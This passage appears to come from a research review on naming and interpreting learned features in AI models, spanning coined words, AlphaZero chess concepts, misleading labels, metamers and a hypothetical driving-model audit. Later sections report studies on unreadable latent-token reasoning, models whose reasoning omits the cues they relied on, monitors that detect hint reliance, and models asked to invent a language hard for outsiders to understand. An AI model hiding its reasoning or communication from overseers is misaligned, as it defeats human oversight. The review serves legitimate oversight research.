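| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions usually worked well. The exception was frequent use of the word "like", which is very easy to describe in English, yet the model's description reproduced only a third of the effect. A poor description from a model is therefore little evidence that a concept is hard to put into words.

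Some answers affected the model but would mislead a person. In an early trial with a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as one of the synonyms. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and had a similar effect on a Gemini model. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The check measures whether a description works on a model, so it can't show whether people would understand it correctly.

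The researchers' summary, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, acknowledges that they don't know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned. The models in these experiments also could only read the new words, not write them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a second list of numbers that lets a model also write the word, which two-way communication would require.

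### A new word for something seen or heard

These words all got their meaning from written responses, but a word for a visual feature would need pictures. Researchers could use the new word to ask a vision-language model whether each picture shows the property, and train the model to answer "yes" for pictures that activate the feature and "no" for similar pictures that don't. A word for an audio feature would need recordings chosen in the same way.

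The information also has to reach the part of the model that processes the word. If a vision-language model's connector discards the property, training on the word alone cannot recover it. The problem is different in a model like CLIP, where the text encoder has to turn the word into an embedding that matches the right pictures. It may be unable to do this for a single-modality concept such as bad cropping.

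The word may also come to mean something that merely accompanies the feature. *Seeing Before Naming* (2026) partly addresses this problem for unfamiliar categories of pictures. Its method learns a short sequence of made-up tokens for each category and places the same tokens in several descriptions, so that the name depends less on the words around it. However, those categories come with labelled examples. To test a word for a feature, one would check whether the model's use of the word follows the feature's activity on new pictures, including ones that activate the feature only moderately.

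Even if people and models use the same new word, they may disagree about what it covers. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave made-up names to 90 objects, ranging from ordinary chairs to things that don't exist. They showed five vision-language models an object with its name, then an altered version, and asked whether both could have that name. Thirty people answered the same question, giving 2,400 judgments in all.

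Changes in shape affected both people's and models' judgments more than changes in texture did, but the models accepted the name for many altered objects when people rejected it. The models also tended not to use a new name for a familiar object, such as "blomwich" for a chair. These were older models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they learned each name from a single picture. Newer models, or models trained on many examples of each word, might match people's judgments better.

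### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a concept from a machine comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess.

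To find a concept, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse sequences it had considered. They looked for a direction in its representation that used as few of the representation's numbers as possible and along which positions in the preferred sequence consistently scored higher. They then kept a concept only if training a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it improved that version's moves in new positions, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that were easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games than from human ones.

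Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new ones. They never saw a name for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

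In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn's new position weakened the opponent's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues can describe each plan, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples of the concept have in common.

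Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But if the standard error reflects differences between concepts, those counts imply that it must be at least 0.3, which would make the evidence weaker than reported. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, mentions that grandmasters often considered AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, which counted as a wrong answer and may have lowered the final scores.

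The study also had no control group of grandmasters. Seeing surprising solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for surprising moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise. A better test would give some players equally surprising AlphaZero moves that don't belong to the same concept. The experiment with a weaker version of AlphaZero did include a comparison of this kind, and that version learned less from randomly chosen positions than from examples of the concept.

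Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim call these chess concepts "alien, but learnable". If the gains are real, the concepts are machine concepts rather than alien ones in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, though learning them may take exceptional knowledge of chess.

### Words that models invent for each other

Models can also coin words without extra training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had one model describe a picture so that another could pick it out from ten. When limited to one word, GPT-4o sometimes made up its own, such as "Surfdog". The team also asked models to invent a concise language and, in another condition, one that outsiders would find hard to understand.

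Fifteen people and four models then tried to identify made-up flags from GPT-4o's descriptions, without seeing its invented vocabulary. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10.

| Kind of description | People | GPT-4o | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English, up to five words | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Concise invented language, one word | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Language meant to be hard for outsiders, up to five words | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

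People did much worse with the invented languages than with English, though still well above chance. GPT-4o did better than people throughout, perhaps because it was interpreting descriptions by another copy of itself. The comparison between English and the concise language isn't entirely fair, since the English descriptions could be five times as long.

Outsiders may have struggled mainly because they didn't have the vocabulary. In one vocabulary, "Lionblade" stands for a lion holding a sword, which anyone can understand after reading the definition. On flags, GPT-4o's accuracy with the hard-to-understand language was 0.98 when it had the vocabulary. Carmeli and colleagues didn't test people with the vocabulary, so the results don't show that the language contained anything people couldn't learn. The words also describe what is in a picture and needn't correspond to features inside either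 model.

### Referring to a feature without understanding it

The main objection to both examples and new words is that they let people refer to a feature without understanding it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept this point, and present a new word as a way to refer to a concept that people may still have to learn. Suppose engineers find an audio feature that becomes active when certain pumps are about to fail, and name it "zib". They can search recordings for zib and discuss it with colleagues. But they may still not know whether the feature responds to a change in the pump's vibration or to the microphone that technicians use when they already suspect a fault, because the name fits both explanations.

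If zib predicts failures reliably in the factory where the engineers tested it, they can use it as an alarm there without knowing what it responds to. That knowledge becomes important when conditions change. If zib depends on the factory's microphones, the alarm may fail when the factory replaces them.

However, an alarm doesn't need a new word, because "feature 4,211" identifies the feature just as well. A coined word is more useful if people discuss the feature often, or if a model has learned to respond to the word in ordinary sentences. Examples can teach people to recognise new cases themselves. As with "that shade", this works only if people can still pick out the property once the examples are out of sight.

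Researchers can test whether people have learned more than a name. Engineers who had studied recordings of zib could be asked to predict its activity on new recordings, including some of healthy pumps made with the suspect microphone and some of failing pumps made with a different one. If they got those cases right, that would suggest they understood something important about the feature, even if they still couldn't describe the sound.

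## Familiar names and the oversight of systems that see and hear

A familiar name, unlike a coined word such as "zib", leads people to assume that a feature behaves as the word suggests. Anthropocentric misreading is the mistake of thinking a feature represents a familiar human concept when the model uses the feature differently.

Suppose a feature of an image model is strongest on photographs of smiling people, but actually tracks visible teeth. Calling it "happiness" would be an anthropocentric misreading. The name fits the photographs, but the feature is also active on a snarling dog and inactive on people who smile with their lips closed. Calling it "beards" would be a labelling error that anyone could catch by looking at the photographs again. Concluding that the model enjoys seeing people smile would be anthropomorphism, or crediting a system with a human mind. An anthropocentric misreading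 can occur even when the feature tracks something everyone understands, such as visible teeth.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a related bias, in which researchers apply human standards to language models without good reason. One form, auxiliary oversight, is to treat every failure on a test as proof that the model lacks the ability. For example, a small model may do badly when asked which of two sentences is better English, yet still give the grammatical one a higher probability. Another form, mechanistic chauvinism, is to deny that a model has an ability because its method differs from the human one. It would be a mistake, for example, to deny that a network can add because its method is unfamiliar, if that method is general.

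Both forms lead people to underestimate a model, though a misread feature can also lead them to overestimate it. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers probably have to start with human concepts, but want them to use those concepts as a first search template and revise them as evidence comes in. They also warn about projection in the study of features, because researchers can find a feature in a network even if it contributes little to what the network does.

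### How a misreading arises

Most naming methods can only return words that people already use, so a misreading can start with the search for a name. Researchers then tend to present the features with the clearest examples. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how far such examples can be trusted. They used openly available SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 to try to reproduce Anthropic's work on naming and steering features. They reproduced the basic results, but a feature for coffee was also active on coffins, perhaps because the two words begin with the same four letters. Features with similar themes were hard to tell apart, and the effect of steering depended on the layer, the strength and the context.

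Automatic labels are based entirely on when a feature is active, as Ronge and colleagues point out. Yet the name "coffee" also suggests that the feature is inactive on coffins and that strengthening it would make the model write about coffee. A label can imply claims about presence, absence, effect and boundary, but the usual evidence supports only the claim about presence. If nobody tests the other three, people will keep misreading the label.

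Names can mislead even when developers build them into a model. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture on a list of named concepts, then uses only those scores to choose a class. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) found that the scores carry information that the names don't describe. Suppose "apron" has an average score of 0.62 for women wearing aprons and 0.58 for men wearing them. A reader would take both scores to mean "apron", but the final step can use the difference as a clue to the person's gender.

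### Part names that miss the part

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, looked for named parts inside image classifiers that they did not retrain. Their method has four steps:

1. For each class, a language model proposes 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for cats.
2. Software draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on a picture, and CLIP scores how well each circled version matches each phrase. This gives one map per phrase.
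3. With these maps fixed, the method finds a direction in the classifier's representation for each phrase, so that the maps and directions together rebuild the classifier's activations as closely as possible.
4. For a new picture, the method works backwards from the classifier's activations and the learned directions to a new map for each phrase.

If *A* holds the activations at every position, *S* the maps and *W* the directions, the third step looks for

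$$\min_{W\ge 0}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A-SW^{\top}\rVert^2$$

To test the directions, the team put the most important ones back one at a time and measured how well the classifier's prediction recovered. They also removed them and measured how much the prediction worsened. On 500 ImageNet classes, a convolutional network scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion, where higher is better on both. In the examples shown, the names also matched the right parts of the images, with "Maple neck" marking the neck of the guitar in several pictures.

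A vision transformer scored 0.98 for insertion but only 0.02 for deletion, and many names did not mark the parts they described. "Large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile. Colour names were more accurate, with "yellow peel" marking the banana.

Akash and colleagues warn that the deletion score isn't comparable with the one for convolutional networks. The transformer's final step reads the class token, which keeps its information when the method alters the patches. The maps are also hard to interpret, because attention mixes information between patches. A patch vector over the rock may hold information about the crocodile, so the map doesn't show that the model uses the rock. Nobody could point to "cold blooded" in a photograph, either. The elephant is a better example of a misreading, because someone who saw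 only the phrase "large ears" would think the model had picked out the ears. Covering the ears and measuring the change in the feature would test this, but the study shows only which parts of the image the maps highlight.

The problem also occurs outside transformers, in a convolutional network that classifies skin lesions. The method placed most of the names on the edge of the lesion or the skin around it. "Fluid filled" formed a ring around a vascular lesion, and "scaly patches" appeared on the margin of a melanoma. The deletion score was 0.418, compared with 0.954 for a network that detects eye diseases. The skin lesion network therefore seems to rely largely on something the named directions miss, probably the texture and colour inside the lesion. A dermatologist who read only the list of names might think that the network uses the same signs as a doctor.

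### Pictures and sounds that only a model recognises

A label can fit every ordinary photograph and still be wrong for less ordinary images. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using model metamers, which are different inputs that a model responds to in the same way. A model stage that kept only average brightness, for example, would respond identically to a fine black-and-white checkerboard and a plain grey square. People have metamers too, such as a pure yellow light and a mixture of other colours that looks the same yellow.

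To make a metamer of a photograph *x*, the researchers started with random noise *x′* and kept adjusting it to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

where *f* gives the activations at one stage of the model. They accepted the result only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of two random natural inputs would, and if the model put both in the same class. Because each stage works only from the output of the one before, a close match at one stage also produces a match at every later stage.

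People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, such as dog and chair. For all ten vision models, people's accuracy fell for metamers from later stages and ended close to chance, about 6%. Many of the pictures looked like noise. Results were similar for two models trained to recognise spoken words, where listeners chose from 793 words and were much less accurate on metamers from late stages. Models trained without class labels had the same problem.

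These results also apply to individual features, because if the whole stage matches, every feature computed from it has nearly the same strength for the metamer as for the original. A feature labeled "dog" could be as active for a patch of apparent noise as for a photograph of a dog. This counts against the claim that the model's category of dogs matches people's, but the label could still be reliable for ordinary photographs, which never contain such noise.

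Changes to a model's training or design made the metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as natural pictures and sounds. Adversarial training, in which the model also learns from inputs altered to mislead it, helped most, according to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Feather and colleagues also found that metamers people could not recognise were generally unrecognisable to other models too. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from features specific to individual models.

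If so, making one picture satisfy several models should help. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, did this by switching between three or four networks while adjusting the picture. Late-stage metamers from groups of convolutional networks were recognisable, while those from a single network were not. Groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking pictures that still scored poorly on recognition. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition by how other networks classified the pictures, so the results don't directly show what people would see.

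### Features that are easy to overlook

The features researchers find may also be a biased sample of what a model uses. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, review experiments in which a small network learned to answer two independent yes-or-no questions about the same input. One answer was a simple function of the input and the other a complicated one. The network got both right on new data, but in its last layer before the output, the simple answer accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%.

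A simplified example shows why variance is a poor guide to importance. Suppose one number in a representation is 3 or −3 depending on the easy answer, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy answer accounts for 90% of the total. But if the output step uses only the sign of each number, both numbers matter equally.

The imbalance arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first. Training a network on the hard question first reduced the imbalance. Complicated features can also take several forms that are not interchangeable, which spreads their variance over more dimensions.

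Many common methods give more weight to features with high variance. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is trained to reduce squared error, and representing a feature that accounts for 5% of the variance reduces that error only slightly. In the experiment, a reconstruction could explain about 95% of the variance and still lose the hard answer completely. Natural language autoencoders use the same kind of score, so their texts could leave out the same kind of information.

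Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. A network that had learned to answer both questions looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy question, and very different from one that had learned only the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field studies the features that are easiest to detect. The effect could be worse if those features are also the easiest to interpret, and therefore to name.

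These were small networks with artificial inputs, although the researchers report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers. Tests that change a feature and measure the effect only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually use the same biased methods to choose which features to change. A strong change to one feature can also mask the effects of others that normally contribute. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, then checking whether the known features account for all of it.

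### A feature labelled "pedestrian"

An invented example shows how a wrong label could affect oversight. A company's driving model has a feature labelled "pedestrian" that actually tracks upright shapes near kerbs. In most street scenes the error makes no difference, because most people in them are standing or walking on the pavement.

An auditor checks 1,000 video frames, 200 of which show a pedestrian. The feature is active in 190 of those and in eight others, which show a post beside the road. It is active in 95% of the frames with pedestrians, and 96% of the frames that activate it show one. Intersection over union is 190/208, or 0.91, an excellent score. However, all ten missed pedestrians are away from the kerb or not upright.

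If the auditor trusts the label, they may wrongly take a log in which the feature stays inactive as evidence that nobody was in the road. When the car slows beside a post, they may mistakenly record that it saw a person and behaved cautiously. They may also approve an alarm that sounds whenever "pedestrian" is active and the car doesn't slow down, but this alarm wouldn't sound for someone who had fallen in the road.

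More frames of the same kind would only make the 95% more precise. A better test separates the properties that usually occur together:

| | Beside the kerb | In the middle of the road |
|---|---|---|
| Person standing | Active | Inactive |
| Person sitting on the ground | Inactive | Inactive |
| Post | Active | Inactive |

A real pedestrian feature would be active in all four cells with a person and inactive for both posts. A few staged or edited scenes per cell would be enough to show that this feature isn't a pedestrian feature.

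The table doesn't show that the car is dangerous, though. The model may detect people in the road with other features that nobody has named. To find out, the auditor could place a dummy in the road and see whether the car brakes, then switch the "pedestrian" feature off and repeat the test. If the car brakes normally both times, something other than that feature is making it brake. Rejecting the model only because it has no single feature for pedestrians would be close to mechanistic chauvinism.

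Strengthening the feature until the car brakes would be weaker evidence, because it would show that the feature can cause braking, but not that it normally does. The findings of Ronge and colleagues are also a reason to repeat such a test at several strengths and in several kinds of scene.

### What written reasoning leaves out

The problem of labels remains even when a vision-language model describes what it sees and explains its answer in words. A caption such as "a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb" is true whether the model detected a person or an upright shape. A reviewer who reads only the caption can't tell which the model detected, or learn what the caption omits.

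A model's written reasoning can also misdescribe a picture and still lead to the right answer, so tests that mark only the final answer can't detect these errors. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) separates the reasoning steps that describe the picture from those that draw conclusions, and uses another vision-language model to check each descriptive step against the picture. When models rewrote only the faulty steps, the rate of false descriptions fell and the answers stayed about as accurate.

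The check doesn't show whether the answer depends on the descriptions, since a model can describe a picture correctly and then answer without using the description. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) tested this dependence in models that reason in both written and visual steps. Altering the visual steps barely changed the answers, while altering the written ones changed them considerably. A reviewer of these models therefore has reason to read the text, but can't assume that the visual evidence beside it supports the answer.

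The text may also omit the cue that mattered most. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models mention biasing cues less often when they appear in a picture than when they appear in the text of a question. The paper also reports that vision-language models, unlike people, don't follow their own stated rules for when to call an object a certain colour. A stated rule is therefore weak evidence of how the model will treat the next picture.

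### Reasoning in visual tokens

Some newer models do part of their reasoning in latent tokens, which are lists of numbers that the model produces in place of written steps and uses in later steps. Developers hope these tokens can hold details of shape and position that are hard to put into words.

In *Mull-Tokens*, Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to use 10 to 40 such tokens. They first trained each token to match a step in a worked solution, either a word or a picture. They then dropped those targets and trained only on the final answer, so the tokens could hold any information that helped. Average accuracy across four tests of spatial reasoning was 3 points higher than the strongest comparison model's, and accuracy on one set of puzzles was 16 points higher. The method does not turn the tokens back into words for a reviewer.

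Better answers don't show that the tokens hold visual reasoning. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found little sign of it in three other models. The tokens were nearly the same for very different pictures and questions, and became more alike as the reasoning continued. In one of the models, Monet, they replaced every latent token with the same list of numbers. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one test and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two others.

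They also wrote 30 multiple-choice questions about the parts of pictures that Monet's tokens should have described. The model answered 76.67% correctly when given the picture, but with only the tokens it did worse than models that guessed from the question alone. The tokens therefore held little visual content that the model could use, though 30 questions is a small test.

Li and colleagues then trained a model to describe the intermediate pictures in words instead. On V\*, a test of finding small details, it scored 85.9%, compared with 83.3% for Monet and 76.4% for the model both started from. When they rewrote its descriptions to support a wrong answer, its score fell to 22.5%. They conclude that written descriptions affect the answer much more than latent tokens do.

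The comparison is less clear than those figures make it look, because a misleading description points to a particular wrong answer and a meaningless token doesn't. A more informative result from the same study is that the model still scored 82.7% on V\* when the team replaced the descriptions in the training data with a single marker, so about two-thirds of the improvement over the starting model didn't depend on the descriptions. On another test, the score was the same with and without them.

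Later studies of latent tokens reached similar conclusions. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that the tokens had little or no effect on four models' answers. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) separated the tokens' contents from the markers that show where the tokens begin and end. In several settings, keeping only the markers preserved 78–100% of the improvement in accuracy. The markers may help by changing how the model attends to the picture.

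Other models do seem to use their tokens. In *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026), the tokens responded to the parts of a picture that mattered for the question. This shows that information reaches the tokens, but not that the answer depends on it. *UniVLR* (2026) reports a result closer to what a reviewer needs to know: accuracy fell when researchers set the tokens to zero, added noise or repeated the first one. However, accuracy can also fall because unusual inputs disrupt a model. In one model that Li and colleagues tested, setting the tokens close to zero made the model repeat itself. Swapping in the tokens from a different picture would be a fairer test.

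*Reason Through the Latent!* (2026) explains how a token can carry information about a picture without affecting the model's answer. The part of the model that writes the answer can usually still attend to the original picture and get the same information there. An overseer who decodes the tokens could therefore end up with an accurate description of the picture that has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

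### Monitoring with and without readable reasoning

Losing readable reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared small text models that reason in words with ones that reason in latent tokens. They added a hint to each question, such as a user's opinion about the answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if it changed its answer to match. Monitors then had to detect this reliance from only the version with the hint.

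The most consistent monitor for both kinds of model was a classifier that read the model's internal activations while the model produced its answer. In mathematics, monitors that read written reasoning could do as well, because a model that copied the hint often gave an answer that didn't follow from its working. Written reasoning was less revealing in everyday question answering, where many lines of reasoning can support the same answer. Turning latent tokens back into text and training a monitor on that text closed the gap in mathematics but not in question answering.

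Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the access to a model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. The models had about a billion parameters and had received extra training that made them rely on hints, so larger models could differ. The classifier also learned from examples in which the researchers already knew whether the hint had changed the answer. A similar monitor for vision would need pictures with and without the cue, which is harder to arrange if nobody has thought of the cue.

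### Oversight without a full translation

Imperfect labels have already helped researchers find and fix faults. ImageNet's pictures of freight cars often include graffiti, so a classifier can learn to treat graffiti as a sign of one. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traced which named features led to a prediction and found one for graffiti among the main contributors. The researchers switched off that feature and misleading features in other classes.

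They then tested how well the model could distinguish pictures showing only the misleading cue from pictures of the real object. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.848. A method that analysed all the training pictures in each class reached 0.917. The researchers found each feature from a single picture. However, they worked with seven classes that earlier work had identified as having such cues, and finding a cue that nobody suspects is harder.

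A label doesn't have to be precise to help with oversight. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looked for features that make a classifier rely on irrelevant properties. When a digit's colour gave away the answer, the automatic labels reliably included the right colour. In a hair-colour classifier, one feature's labels included "hair", "black ash", "nebula" and "raven". Its strongest examples all showed dark hair. The researchers couldn't tell exactly what the feature stood for, but their experiments in reducing the bias indicated that it contributed to the bias.

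These cases support the view that people can oversee a model by looking at what it does and what happens when someone changes it, without fully describing in words what it represents. Ronge and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their work on language models, and argue that reliably predicting and controlling a model's output should take priority over interpreting its features.

Tests of behaviour also leave a gap, because nobody can try every street scene or recording. Labels can help by suggesting which situations to try. An auditor who treated the label "pedestrian" as a guess would test the feature on a post beside the kerb and on a person in the middle of the road, and either scene would reveal the mistake in the label.
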